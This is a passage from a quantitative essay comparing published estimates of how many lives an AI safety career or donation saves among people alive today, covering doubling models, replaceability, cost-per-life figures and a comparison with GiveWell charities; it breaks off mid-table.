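One model supposes that risk falls by the same number of percentage points each time the workforce doubles. The author guessed that 100,000 people would be an ideal workforce, and that growing from nothing to that size would remove 20 percentage points of risk. There are 16.6 doublings between one person and 100,000, so each doubling removes 1.2 points. For a workforce of n people:

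Risk removed by one more person ≈ 0.2 ÷ (n × ln 100,000)

When the field has 350 people, one more career removes 49 microdooms. That is about 400,000 expected lives if the catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people. The result depends much more on the field's current size than on its ideal size. The formula gives fewer than 9 microdooms if the field already has 2,000 people, whereas raising the ideal size to 10 million while keeping the current size at 350 lowers the result only to 35.

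Another model allows for differences between people. It assumes that the 350 people have already removed ten percentage points of risk, an average of 286 microdooms each, and that a tenth of them did 90% of this. The median person then removes 31 microdooms, and someone at the 90th percentile removes 269, which is below the average. The remaining model assumes that growing from 350 people to 10,000 would remove ten percentage points at a steady rate, or 10 microdooms per person.

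The three models therefore give between 82,000 and 2.3 million lives saved per career among people alive today. The author concluded only that a career averts at least one microdoom, and even that depends on risk reductions of ten or twenty percentage points, for which the post gives no evidence. A reader who agrees with the superforecasters' 0.38% can't use these inputs, because a risk below 1% can't fall by ten percentage points.

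### From one life a year to 25,000

The April 2026 LessWrong estimate is a guess at what the whole field would achieve, divided by the amount of work. The calculation is in life-years, with the result converted to lives at 40 life-years per life.

In the low case, the field has a 1% chance of reducing the risk of extinction by 1%, and 10,000 researchers work on it for 20 years. Multiplying the 83 billion life-years at stake by 0.01 × 0.01 gives 8.3 million life-years, or 830 per researcher. Each year of work therefore saves about 40 life-years, or one life. This is slightly worse than donating £3,000 a year, which Effective Altruism UK advertises as saving 1.2 lives.

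In the middle case, 2,500 researchers working for five years have a 50% chance of reducing the risk by 5%. About 500 billion life-years are at stake, including 89 billion for people not yet born. The researchers therefore save 12.5 billion life-years in expectation, or one million per researcher per year of work. At 40 life-years per life, each researcher saves an expected 25,000 lives a year.

Both results count life-years converted into "lives", not people. Each death in the low case loses only ten life-years, so four deaths make up one "life". The UN survival figures imply that 6.0 billion people alive today would still be living after 30 years, when extinction happens in the low case, and 7.6 billion after ten years, when it happens in the middle case. By a count of people, one researcher-year saves about three of those alive today in the low case and about 15,000 in the middle case.

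The results still differ by a factor of 5,000. In the middle case, the field's expected reduction in risk is 250 times as large and takes one-sixteenth as many researcher-years. Both cases multiply everyone's remaining years by the percentage reduction, without including a probability of extinction, so the 1% and 5% work as absolute reductions. If the author meant relative cuts to a 10% risk, all the results should be one-tenth as large.

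A reader asked whether most AI safety researchers are really working on product safety. The author replied that anyone who thinks only 200 of the roughly 2,000 researchers are doing useful work could adjust the estimate. Dividing by 200 instead of 2,000 makes each useful researcher's effect ten times larger, but a newcomer with a one-in-ten chance of being useful has the same expected effect as before.

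### The career calculator

A student's career calculator, published in 2026, applies the doubling model from the previous section to work instead of money. Each doubling of the field's total work removes 5% of the remaining risk, and the total is about 15,000 researcher-years. The student expected to graduate in 2029 and work for 3.6 years before AI made the career pointless, whether the outcome was good or bad. The calculator counts each of the first two years as 0.3 of an average researcher-year and each of the next two as 0.7, so the career adds up to 1.7 researcher-years. It then keeps only 30% of the effect, because someone else might have done the same job.

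The calculator's result of $5.1 million a year in charitable donations includes a discount on the value of such donations. Its figure of 90 billion people is based on assumptions of 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance in each generation that something other than AI ends humanity, which together give 165 billion future people. The calculator halves that number because civilisation might recover from an AI catastrophe, then adds the people now alive. Counting only the 8.2 billion people alive today divides the result by 11, to about $460,000 a year.

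The result may also be twice as high as it should be. With the student's stated inputs, the doubling formula values a whole career at $6.9 million, but the calculator gives $13.6 million before the discount. To get the higher figure, the field total would have to be about 7,600 researcher-years, or each doubling would have to cut risk by nearly 10%. The student has since warned that other numbers in the post, in addition to the probability of catastrophe, are probably wrong.

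The formula can also give present lives directly. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1%, each doubling removes 5% of it, and the field has already done 15,000 researcher-years of work. The factor for a 5% cut per doubling is 0.074, so one more researcher-year saves:

0.01 × 0.074 ÷ 15,000 × 8.2 billion ≈ 400 lives

With a 5% risk, it saves about 2,000. With a 1% risk and a cut of only 0.5% per doubling, it saves about 40.

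| Estimate | Published result | Present people saved per year of work |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, low case | 1 life per year | 3 |
| Career calculator, as reported | $5.1 million per year | 86 |
| Doubling formula, 1% risk | – | 400 |
| LessWrong, middle case | 25,000 lives per year | 15,000 |
| Microdoom post, doubling model | 49 microdooms per career | 40,000, if a career lasts ten years |

The calculator's result is lower than the doubling formula's mainly because it describes a beginner whom others could partly replace. The microdoom post is at the high end of the table because each doubling there removes 1.2 percentage points of risk, 24 times the 0.05 points in the 1% example. The post also divides by 350 people instead of 15,000 researcher-years. Some of the gap between those two numbers is justified because a career lasts many years, but the post doesn't say how many.

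### The next person and the average person

A 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated the value of a career in AI safety from the average effect of people in the field. It gave researchers together a 10% chance of averting a disaster that would otherwise happen, in scenarios where safety work might matter, and divided this chance by the expected number of researchers.

A commenter objected that we should expect the next researcher to achieve less than the average one. If 1,000 researchers have a 10% chance of averting disaster, 500 would probably have much more than a 5% chance, so the second 500 would add less than the first.

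The author accepted the point and added a correction, which depends on how much of its effect the field would keep if it were half the size. The correction assumes that each additional person's effect is smaller than the last person's by a fixed percentage. If h is the share of the effect that half the field would achieve:

Next person's effect ÷ average effect = a × e^(−a) ÷ (1 − e^(−a)), where a = 2 × ln(h ÷ (1 − h))

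| Share of the effect that half the field would achieve | Next person's effect, as a share of the average |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 75% | 27% |
| 90% | 5% |

The LessWrong estimate needs the same correction. If half as many researchers would achieve three quarters as much, its middle case falls from 15,000 present lives per researcher-year to about 4,100. The microdoom post has a similar gap between the average person's contribution and the next person's. Its doubling model implies that the first 350 people removed 10.2 percentage points of risk, or about 290 microdooms each, which is nearly the same as the average in its model of unequal researchers. The next person removes 49, about a sixth as many.

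The commenter suggested assuming that each doubling of the field's total work cuts risk by a fixed percentage. They thought that with a cut of 5–10%, the result could be similar to the original or a bit smaller. The student took the 5% from this remark and made it the default in a calculator for choosing careers, though the commenter had offered it as an illustration. The student found no measurement to replace it and said it was the input they were least confident about.

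Another commenter doubted that anyone could write down how research effort turns into safety. A brilliant researcher might have no chance of solving the problem alone, while a whole organisation using the same approach might succeed. In that case, the next person could contribute more than the average researcher. Assuming that each doubling of total work removes a fixed 5% of the remaining risk rules this out and limits what a very large field could do. A hundredfold increase in work is 6.6 doublings, which would remove only 29% of the risk. Anyone who thinks that a hundred times as much good work would nearly solve the problem needs a higher percentage, or one that rises at some point as the work increases.

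The result also depends on how good the newcomer will be. The 2022 author argued that someone who doesn't yet know where they will rank should use the average researcher's effect, even though most people will fall below it. A reader replied that people can often make a reasonable guess. For example, someone with published research and a place on a top doctoral programme can expect to achieve much more than someone without either. The calculator's figure of 0.3 for beginners comes from a study of Norwegian universities, where the less productive half of academics wrote 15% of the publications. In the microdoom post, the median person achieves about a ninth of the average. The Norwegian figure has better evidence behind it because publications are easier to count than reductions in risk, but it doesn't measure risk reduction.

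### How many people already do this work

The latest detailed count, from September 2025, found about 1,100 people working full-time on AI safety. About 600 did technical research, and 500 did policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. A 2022 count by the same author found 400. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. The LessWrong estimate uses 2,500 in its middle case, based on figures of around 2,000 that its author heard in several conversations, plus an allowance for growth.

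The 2025 count is rough. It was made by finding organisations with an AI search tool, visiting their websites and estimating how many people at each worked on safety. A member of one research centre replied that it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. Someone at another institute, listed with 25, thought that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the relevant problems. The count also lists only 40 people at Anthropic. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people. That claim rests on a rough estimate of staffing at the AI companies.

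The doubling formula depends on the total work done so far, which we can estimate from headcount. The number of technical researchers has grown by about 21% a year. If the whole field has always grown at that rate, its running total is about five times its current headcount, or roughly 7,000 researcher-years by late 2026 and 15,000 by 2030. The student's figure of 15,000 therefore suits a career that starts in 2029, and about half that figure suits someone who starts now. At a 1% risk, that person's first year of work would save about 870 people alive today instead of 400, unless others would have done the same work later anyway.

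A total based on safety organisations may leave out most of the relevant research. Volunteers used a language model to classify every paper accepted at the three largest machine-learning conferences. They found 9 papers on AI safety in 2019 and 999 in 2026, with one of the 2026 conferences still to come. Of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text they could check, 150 were linked to a known safety organisation or funder. The true share is somewhat higher, because the method missed some links. If the other authors' work counts equally, the whole field is about six times as large as the part linked to these organisations and funders, and a researcher-year saves about 65 lives instead of 400.

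That correction is probably too large. Many of the papers have little to do with extinction, and safety organisations publish much of their work outside conferences. The cut in risk per doubling would also need to change, as it did when company spending was added to the total.

### Who would have done the job otherwise

All the estimates apart from the calculator's assume that a newcomer's work comes on top of everyone else's. But a person who takes a job often keeps somebody else out of it:

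Work added = newcomer's output − output of the person who would have had the job + whatever that person does for AI safety instead

Suppose the newcomer produces one researcher-year per year and the runner-up would have produced 0.7 in the same job. If the runner-up leaves the field, the newcomer adds 0.3. If the runner-up finds an equally useful safety job that would otherwise have stayed empty, the newcomer adds 1.0.

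The student chose 30% by judgement and defended it with figures from a large training programme. Applications there were growing by 80% a year, while the number of researchers working in the field grew by 25%. The student took this as evidence that newcomers are not fully replaceable. It could just as well mean that a growing number of rejected applicants are waiting to take each place, and we can't tell from the growth rates alone whether those applicants are good enough.

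Interviews with employers help to explain the gap. In late 2025 MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a shortage of senior people to supervise beginners. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so organisations turn away promising candidates even when they have money to pay them. Organisations prefer to hire people who can set their own direction and contribute immediately.

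Under these conditions, a beginner who takes a supervised place mostly displaces another beginner, while a senior researcher creates new places. For example, a senior researcher who does one researcher-year of work per year and makes room for three beginners, who each do 0.3, adds 1.9 researcher-years per year. A beginner who does 0.3 and is 70% replaceable adds 0.09. At 400 lives per researcher-year, the senior researcher saves about 760 people alive today per year of work, and the beginner saves 36.

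The shortage of supervisors may get worse. A review of hiring in spring 2026 estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete technical research fellowships during the year, roughly as many as the highest estimates of the number of people in the whole field. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The reviewer thought they reject many good candidates more or less at random, because staff have so little time for each application. If so, the person who just missed a place may be nearly as good as the one who got it.

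People in some jobs outside research are harder to replace. According to the same review, only 30 to 60 people in the world make grants for AI safety, and organisations struggle to find experienced heads of operations. Hundreds of people may apply for a general role and none be suitable. If the post would otherwise stay empty, the person who fills it adds the full value of their work. But their effect is hard to express in researcher-years, because it consists mainly of work they enable other people to do.

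AI systems are also changing which researchers are hard to replace. The organisations that MATS Research interviewed expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for routine technical work and more people with the judgement to choose research directions and check what AI systems produce. The student would graduate within that period, so even 0.3 of an average researcher's output may be too high an estimate for the first two years.

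How much a researcher adds also depends on the type of research. According to *When Is AI Safety Research Harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, highly theoretical safety research might never happen without the people now doing it, so their work adds to the total amount of research. Experiments on AI systems have a smaller effect, because others are more likely to do them anyway. The post also warns that safety research can make AI systems more useful and so more likely to be deployed. If making AI safe is very hard, some systems that developers believe are safe will not be.

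Readers of the calculator raised the same possibility, and one believed that much past safety work had done harm by making AI easier to sell. The student suggested giving safety work a 90% chance of reducing risk by 10% per doubling and a 10% chance of increasing it by the same amount. The average reduction is then 8%, so the expected lives saved fall by a fifth. They fall by 60% if the chance of harm is 30%, and to zero if it is 50%.

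## Published costs per life saved and why they differ

A handful of people have multiplied all the factors together and published a cost per life saved. With each author's central inputs, the results range from about $60 to about $130,000. Most are from forum posts and comments, and one is from a journal article. The authors disagree most about how much it costs to remove a given share of the risk.

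### An estimate built on the cost of health systems

The highest figure comes from *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, which covers every cause of human extinction, not only AI. Lewis put the risk at 1% over the century, or one in 10,000 each year. He supposed that spending $1 billion in a year would remove a hundredth of that year's risk, which is a reduction of one in a million. With 7.6 billion people alive, this gives:

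Expected lives saved = 7.6 billion × 0.000001 = 7,600

Cost per life saved = $1 billion ÷ 7,600 ≈ $130,000

At his 32.5 remaining years per person, $130,000 per life saved is about $4,000 per life-year. His published mean is higher, at $9,200 per life-year with a range of $1,500 to $26,000, because he entered the inputs as ranges and the least favourable combinations raise the average. Most other authors multiply single numbers, so the $130,000 is the fairer figure to compare with theirs.

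The result depends heavily on whether the $1 billion is spent once or every year. A reader of the post took it to be the cost of the reduction for the whole century and got about $40 per life-year, a hundredth of the right answer. Lewis explained that the money has to be spent every year, so removing 1% of the century's risk costs $100 billion. If a single payment of $1 billion were enough, the cost would be about $1,300 per life, or about $2,700 after allowing for the people who would die of other causes before a catastrophe.

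Lewis took the 1% from Millett and Snyder-Beattie. Their $250 billion figure is based on a World Bank estimate that spending $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years would bring human and animal health systems up to minimum standards and prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extended the spending over a century, allowing for cheaper upkeep and occasional upgrades. They kept the 20% reduction for ordinary attacks and outbreaks but assumed only a 1% reduction in extinction risk, because anyone trying to kill everybody would probably design a pathogen to defeat medical treatment.

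They asked whether the same spending does more good by preventing small biological attacks or extinction. As they point out, the $250 billion doesn't affect that ranking, because a cheaper programme would improve both results equally. Lewis's cost per life does depend on the price, and he used $100 billion without explaining why he lowered the figure. He also applied the 1% to all causes of extinction. With the original $250 billion, his cost per life would be about $330,000.

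Millett and Snyder-Beattie made an estimate for policymakers who care mainly about the near future, discounting costs and benefits in later years. With their highest risk, a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic causes extinction by 2100, they got $770 per life-year at a 1% discount rate and $1,300 at 5%. These figures still include people not yet born. If 10 billion people are alive at any time, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume, a 1% discount rate counts about a trillion life-years, whereas the people alive in 2025 have about 390 billion left. Counting only those people, without discounting and with the risk spread evenly over a century, gives a cost of about $11,000 per life-year.

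### Estimates that start from AI research

A commenter on Lewis's post repeated a calculation they had made a year earlier for AI alone. They assumed that AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years and that an extra $1 billion for safety research would remove 1% of that risk. This would save an expected 8 million of 8 billion people, at $125 each. The commenter said these inputs were probably a little too optimistic, but still preferred work on AI risk to work on poverty as a way of helping people alive today.

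Lifland's estimate from 2022 has the same form and three times the cost. He was testing the claim that existential risk deserves priority even for people who ignore future generations. He took the 80,000 Hours figure of $100 million a year for a 1% relative cut, assumed thirty years of spending, and used Ord's 10% risk:

Cost per life saved = $3 billion ÷ (8 billion × 10% × 1%) = $375

Lifland said he was, if anything, less optimistic than 80,000 Hours about what the money would achieve. He also thought the best AI safety grants achieved much more per dollar than the last money spent.

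The same post also estimates the cost per life saved for two other risks. For biological risk, the $250 billion programme and a 3% risk give $104,167 per life, which his hundredfold adjustment lowers to about $1,000. For nuclear war, he assumed a 40% chance over a century, 5 billion deaths and a cost of $25 billion to cut the risk by 1%, which gives $1,250 per life. The nuclear war estimate is the only one of his calculations in which some people survive.

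Before the adjustment, removing 1% of biological risk costs 83 times as much as removing 1% of AI risk. After it, the costs are close, at $2.4 billion for biological risk and $3 billion for AI risk. If Lifland had used the unadjusted biological cost for AI, his $375 figure would have been about $31,000. The ranking of the two causes in his post therefore depends on the size of the adjustment.

An even lower figure comes from the Causal Networks Model, built by two people at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of whom described it in a comment on Lewis's post. They put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2050 at 7% and assumed that 10,000 researchers working for ten years would lower it to 6%. At £50,000 per researcher-year, this work would cost £5 billion. They also assumed that a catastrophe would cause 9.8 billion people to lose 25 *quality-adjusted life-years* each, which count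 a year in poor health as less than a full year. The result was £2 per quality-adjusted life-year, or about £51 per life.

The model puts the number of years at stake at 245 billion, close to Lewis's 247 billion, because it has more people losing fewer years each. Nearly all of the difference between £2 and $4,000 therefore comes from assumptions about how likely a catastrophe is and how much it costs to prevent. The modeller later thought the true cost was at least 10 to 100 times higher. The 7% seemed much too high in retrospect, researchers cost at least twice as much as the model assumed, and the figure for what they could achieve was "just pulled from the air".

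### A model of one more researcher

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares AI safety with preparing to produce food in ways that need little sunlight, such as growing mushrooms or seaweed, in case a nuclear war or a volcano darkens the sky. Most of this journal article concerns the long-term future, for which it favours food, but it also gives a cost for AI safety of $16 to $12,000 per life saved among people alive today.

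They adapted the AI part from an unpublished model by the Oxford Prioritisation Project, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey. It has four steps, and every input is a range. The averages are:

1. AI has about a 5.4% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within 100 years. This combines two estimates. One takes a 16% risk from all causes and attributes 26% of it to AI, which makes 4.2%. The other is a direct guess of 8%. The first counts for two thirds of the result.
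2. By the time dangerous systems arrive, 500 researchers will be working on safety, and doubling their total work would avert another 3% of the catastrophes. That is 0.006% per extra researcher on average. With diminishing returns, the first extra researcher achieves about 1.4 times the average.
3. Each researcher who joins today leads to 2.3 researchers in the eventual field, including themselves.
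4. A researcher costs $6 million over a whole career.

Multiplying the averages gives:

Relative cut in risk per researcher = 3% ÷ 500 × 1.4 × 2.3 ≈ 0.0193%

Expected lives saved = 9 billion × 5.4% × 0.0193% ≈ 94,000

Cost per life saved = $6 million ÷ 94,000 ≈ $64

The result is near the low end of the published range of $16 to $12,000 per life because a small chance of a very large benefit raises the average benefit. That range may be out of date. Denkenberger and colleagues also report how much each dollar spent on AI safety adds to humanity's expected potential, and assuming 9 billion deaths, those figures convert to about $11 to $5,600 per life. The published range may come from an earlier set of inputs, since they had raised several of the numbers in the original model.

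Two of the steps favor AI safety. The model counts the work of the 1.3 extra people each researcher brings in but not their pay, an omission noted in the article. It also puts the expected eventual size of the field at 500 researchers, which the field had already passed by 2025. If the eventual field has 2,500 researchers and the extra recruits also cost $6 million each, the cost rises to about $800 per life saved, based on a population of 8.2 billion.

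The article tests how its conclusions change when the inputs on food are less favourable, but it does not do the same for the AI inputs. The AI inputs can affect the results even when nobody's opinion about AI has changed. An earlier version, *Cost-effectiveness of foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, 2018), reported that changing the statistical distributions in the AI model had made AI safety look twice as cost-effective.

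### The estimates on common inputs

The next table gives the inputs behind each result. For Lewis and for Denkenberger and colleagues, the last column uses single central values instead of the published ranges.

| Estimate | People | Probability of catastrophe | Fatality share | Relative cut in risk | Money | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis, all causes | 7.6 billion | 0.01% in one year | 1 | 1% | $1 billion | $130,000 |
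| Lifland, AI | 8 billion | 10% in a century | 1 | 1% | $3 billion | $375 |
| Comment on Lewis's post, AI | 8 billion | 10% in 50 years | 1 | 1% | $1 billion | $125 |
| Causal Networks Model, all causes | 9.8 billion | 7% by 2050 | 1 | 14% | £5 billion | £51 |
| Denkenberger and colleagues, AI | 9 billion | 5.4% in a century | 1 | 0.0193% | $6 million | $64 |

The populations of 9 billion and 9.8 billion include people who had not been born when the estimates were made. Using 8.2 billion instead excludes those people, but raises the cost per life saved by only 10% to 20%.

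To make the estimates comparable, the table below keeps each estimate's cost of removing 1% of the risk and replaces the other inputs with shared values. It assumes that an AI catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people alive today (a fatality share of 1) and uses three probabilities of catastrophe: 0.38% from superforecasters and 3% from AI experts in the 2022 tournament, and 10% from Ord.

| Estimate | Price of removing 1% of the risk | Cost per life at 0.38% | At 3% | At 10% |
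|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | $100 billion | $320,000 | $41,000 | $12,000 |
| Lifland | $3 billion | $9,600 | $1,200 | $370 |
| Comment on Lewis's post | $1 billion | $3,200 | $410 | $120 |
| Causal Networks Model | £350 million | £1,100 | £140 | £43 |
| Denkenberger and colleagues | $310 million | $1,000 | $130 | $38 |

Lifland's result at 0.38% would be about $9,900 with his own population of 8 billion, so updating the population to 8.2 billion hardly matters. Changing the probability makes every cost 26 times as high in the 0.38% column as in the last column. Costs vary more between authors, since Lewis's cost per life saved is about 320 times that of Denkenberger and colleagues.

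Lewis's cost per life saved comes from improving health systems, not from work on AI. Among the three estimates that start from AI, the highest cost is only about ten times the lowest. If Lewis's figure is set aside, the probability of catastrophe is therefore a bigger concern than which of these three estimates to believe, although all three could be wrong in the same direction.

The table assumes that a given sum removes the same share of the risk whether the risk is large or small. This is an especially big change for the Causal Networks Model, which assumed an absolute cut of one percentage point. A 0.38% risk can't fall by that much, so the table uses the equivalent relative cut of one seventh. If the 1% in the 80,000 Hours figure was meant as an absolute cut, Lifland's $3 billion would save lives at about $37 each for any starting risk of at least 1%.

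### Why Lewis's figure is 350 times Lifland's

Lewis and Lifland use the same formula and the same 1% relative cut, so the gap between them is easy to divide up:

| Input | Lewis | Lifland | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending per year | $1 billion | $100 million | 10 times |
| Years of spending | 100 | 30 | 3.3 times |
| Probability over the century | 1% | 10% | 10 times |
| Population | 7.6 billion | 8 billion | 1.05 times |
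| Cost per life | $130,000 | $375 | 350 times |

The first two rows together make up the 33-fold difference in the price of removing 1% of the risk. Annual spending differs partly because the two estimates cover different kinds of work. Lewis's figure is based on the cost of improving hospitals and veterinary services worldwide, while Lifland's is for a modest increase in funding for a small field. Both prices could be about right for the programmes behind them. If so, AI research would, as one might expect, be a cheaper way to reduce extinction risk than general healthcare.

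The number of years is much less meaningful, because Lifland assumed thirty. If he had assumed a hundred, as Lewis did, his result would have been $1,250 per life, and the two results would have differed by a factor of about 105 instead of 350.

Lewis and Lifland disagree by more than the tenfold difference in probability, because Lewis's 1% covers extinction from every cause and Lifland's 10% covers AI alone. Lewis thought his figures were on the conservative side for the field, and readers of his post agreed. One reader, who built the Causal Networks Model, preferred a risk of 5% before 2100. If that risk applied to the century, Lewis's cost would fall to about $26,000 per life. Another, who wrote an 80,000 Hours article on extinction, also put the risk above 1% and thought people could reduce it much more cheaply than Lewis supposed.

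Part of the gap also comes from two factors that Lifland left out. First, an AI catastrophe might not kill everyone. If it kills half of humanity on average, as Greenblatt guesses for an AI takeover, Lifland's cost per life saved doubles to $750. Second, some people alive today would die of other causes before the catastrophe. If the risk is spread evenly over the century, accounting for these deaths roughly doubles the cost again, to about $1,500. Lewis's figure needs neither correction because it covers the risk of extinction in a single year. Correcting Lifland's estimate for both factors reduces the gap to about 85 times.

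The same corrections reverse the order of the two other main estimates. With the central inputs as published, Denkenberger and colleagues' cost per life saved is about one-sixth of Lifland's. Both estimates assume the same total spending, $3 billion, which Denkenberger and colleagues reach with 500 researchers at $6 million each. But they expect a doubling to remove 3% of the risk instead of 1%. Diminishing returns make the first dollars of the doubling 1.4 times as effective as the average, and treating recruits as unpaid lowers the cost per life by a further factor of 2.3. A lower probability of catastrophe cancels about half of this advantage. Assuming a larger field, paying the recruits, and applying the two corrections just made to Lifland's figure raises their cost per life from $64 to about $3,400, more than twice Lifland's corrected $1,500.

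All of these estimates are too high because they omit smaller disasters that work to prevent extinction would probably also prevent. Another commenter on Lewis's post, using engineered pandemics as the example, would not have been surprised if including these made the work ten times as valuable. The effect may be smaller for AI. If safety work prevents catastrophes with survivors as effectively as it prevents extinction, the tournament experts' forecasts imply that counting those catastrophes would lower an extinction-only estimate of the cost per life saved by between 25% and 60%.

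### Which numbers anyone has measured

Population is the only input that comes from something like a census. A few costs are also tied to real prices. Employers know what a researcher earns, and the World Bank worked out what health systems need. These costs are still uncertain, but their errors are small compared with those in the other inputs. For example, Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that a researcher's career costs $3 million to $10 million, and that doubling the work would avert 0.1% to 10% of catastrophes.

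The probabilities are opinions. Lewis chose 1% to be cautious, and Lifland used Ord's judgement. The builder of the Causal Networks Model thought the 7% came from a survey at a conference. Denkenberger and colleagues chose a distribution whose average matches Ord's figure for existential risk from all causes, but they attributed only about a quarter of that risk to AI, compared with about 60% in Ord's own figures.

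Nobody has measured how much a given amount of spending reduces risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe their 1% reduction as a conservative assumption, and a forum commenter pointed out that the true effect of their $250 billion could just as well be 0.1%, 10% or 50%. Over that range, Lifland's unadjusted cost for biological risk would vary from about $2,100 to $1 million per life. Lewis's estimate, Lifland's estimate and the $125 estimate all use a 1% reduction, but this agreement means nothing because each pairs the 1% with a different amount of money, and the result depends on the ratio between the two.

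The estimates are also less independent than they look. Lewis's figure and Lifland's figure for biological risk both rest on Millett and Snyder-Beattie's assumption, and Lifland used his biological estimate as a guide for nuclear war. Lifland's figures for AI and biological risk both use Ord's probabilities. Denkenberger's 2018 and 2022 results come from successive versions of one AI model. The 2022 article uses that model for lack of any other known credible public one, and attributes the shortage to how few people work on existential risk.

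Averaging all the published costs would therefore count several guesses twice. The estimates of the price of reducing AI risk have only three starting points: one sentence from 80,000 Hours, the Oxford model, and the round number in the $125 comment. All three come from people in or close to effective altruism, who may share the same reasons for optimism. The corrected figures of $1,500 and $3,400 are close together, but both would be ten times too low if safety research removes only a tenth as much risk as assumed.

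## Comparison with charities that save lives now

Whether $1,500 or $3,400 is a good price for saving a life depends on what else the money could do. Most writers compare these figures with the cost of saving a life through GiveWell's recommended charities, which protect young children in poor countries from malaria and other diseases.

### What GiveWell's figure measures

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives an average cost per life saved for each of four programmes, covering grants from 2022 to 2024:

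| Programme | Charity | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | Helen Keller Intl | $3,500 |
| Malaria medicine | Malaria Consortium | $4,000 |
| Cash incentives for vaccination | New Incentives | $4,500 |
| Malaria nets | Against Malaria Foundation | $5,500 |

The averages cover places with different costs. GiveWell (2021), on a page it still updates, compares two March 2024 grants for malaria medicine. It expected to save a life for about $3,500 in the Nigerian state of Borno and $6,500 in Togo, where treating a child costs twice as much.

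A net costs only about $6, but most children who get one would have survived without it. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) works through the numbers for Uganda. It costs about $22 to get one more child under five to sleep under a net, so $1 million protects about 45,000 children, for about two years. Malaria and related causes kill 0.64% of unprotected children each year, and nets prevent 51% of those deaths:

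Deaths averted = 45,000 × 2 × 0.0064 × 0.51 ≈ 294

This works out to about $3,400 per life. GiveWell then makes several adjustments, including a 32% reduction in the estimated benefit because other funders might have paid for the nets anyway, and ends up at about $5,000.

The 51% comes mainly from a review of 23 randomised trials, GiveWell's primary evidence on nets. In the five trials that measured child deaths, with about 200,000 participants, nets reduced deaths from all causes by 17%. The malaria death rate is less certain because many of the countries keep poor records. For Uganda, GiveWell's likely range is 0.3% to 0.9% a year. GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness figures "extremely rough", but they rest on far better evidence than any estimate for AI risk.

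GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes its largest grant so far, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects the grant to prevent 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 per death prevented. It estimates that the grant does 16 times as much good per dollar as its benchmark of giving cash to people in poverty, with a likely range of 5.4 to 20.8 times. If the cost per life saved is inversely proportional to the good done per dollar, that range corresponds to about $3,200 to $12,200 per life.

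The nets will be distributed between 2027 and 2029. By mid-2028, about four in ten children under five will have been born after the grant was made, so counting only people alive in May 2026, as this measure does for AI risk, would raise the cost to above $6,000 per life saved.

These figures are also averages over whole grants, while a donor needs the marginal cost. The charities have diminishing returns, as AI safety does, because GiveWell fills the most cost-effective gaps first. A donation to its best programme therefore frees GiveWell's own money for the next best. GiveWell expects to grant more than $1 billion in 2026, up from $418 million in 2025, and it now funds programmes as little as six times as cost-effective as the benchmark. If an extra donation pays for a programme at that minimum, with the same mix of benefits as the Congolese grant, saving a life costs about $11,000.

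### The break-even price of risk

At $3,000 per life, a fall of one percentage point in the risk of extinction is worth $240 billion to someone who counts only present people:

8 billion × 0.01 × $3,000 = $240 billion

In 2021, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours published almost the same break-even price, $234 billion, which is consistent with a population of 7.8 billion. With 8.2 billion people and GiveWell's current averages of $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved, the price is between $290 billion and $450 billion. It has risen mostly because saving a life through charity has become more expensive. If the catastrophe would kill only half of humanity, the price halves.

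Todd thought that spending $234 billion could probably lower total existential risk from 16%, Ord's estimate, to 15%, since the world was spending less than $300 million a year on the top priorities for reducing it. He suggested that the first percentage point might cost as little as $10 billion, which would save lives about 20 times as cheaply as GiveWell's charities. The next point might cost $100 billion or more, which would save lives at most about twice as cheaply as those charities.

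### A child's life and an average life

The break-even price counts every life equally, but a small child saved from malaria usually has more years left than the average living person. The 2026 career calculator assumes that a child saved at age two would live another 58 years. The average person alive today has about 48 years left, according to UN figures. People alive today who survive until 2055 would lose an average of about 30 years of life if a catastrophe killed them then.

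Suppose a charity saves a child for $4,000. To buy life-years at the same price, work on AI risk would have to save a life for $3,300 if the catastrophe would happen now, or $2,100 if it would happen in 2055. The corrected estimates of $1,500 and $3,400 per life spread the risk over a century, which leaves the people saved with about 30 years each on average, as in the 2055 case. Compared with the $2,100 threshold, AI risk work buys life-years more cheaply than the charity at $1,500 per life, but not at $3,400.

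GiveWell considers more than the number of years saved. In its 2023 analysis of nets, it gave a value of 116 to preventing a death from malaria before the age of five and 73 to preventing a later one. About 8% of the world's population is under five, so preventing the death of an average living person would have a value of about 76, and the price to beat would be $2,600. This is approximate because GiveWell chose the 73 for people who die of malaria, not for everyone in the world over five.

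Comparing only deaths also leaves out some of the charities' benefits. GiveWell attributes about a third of the main benefits of nets in Uganda to the higher incomes that children who avoid malaria may earn as adults. It regards the evidence for this effect as speculative, and its estimate already includes a heavy discount.

### The discount for short AI timelines

If powerful AI arrives soon, saving a child today may achieve less than it seems. The child might die in an AI catastrophe a few years later. If AI goes well, it might cure malaria and end poverty so quickly that the child would have survived without the donation. The student allowed for both possibilities by estimating how much of a donation's value would remain in three cases:

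| Case | Probability | Share of value kept | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives and goes well | 28.5% | 10% | 2.9% |
| AI catastrophe | 0.2% | 3% | less than 0.1% |
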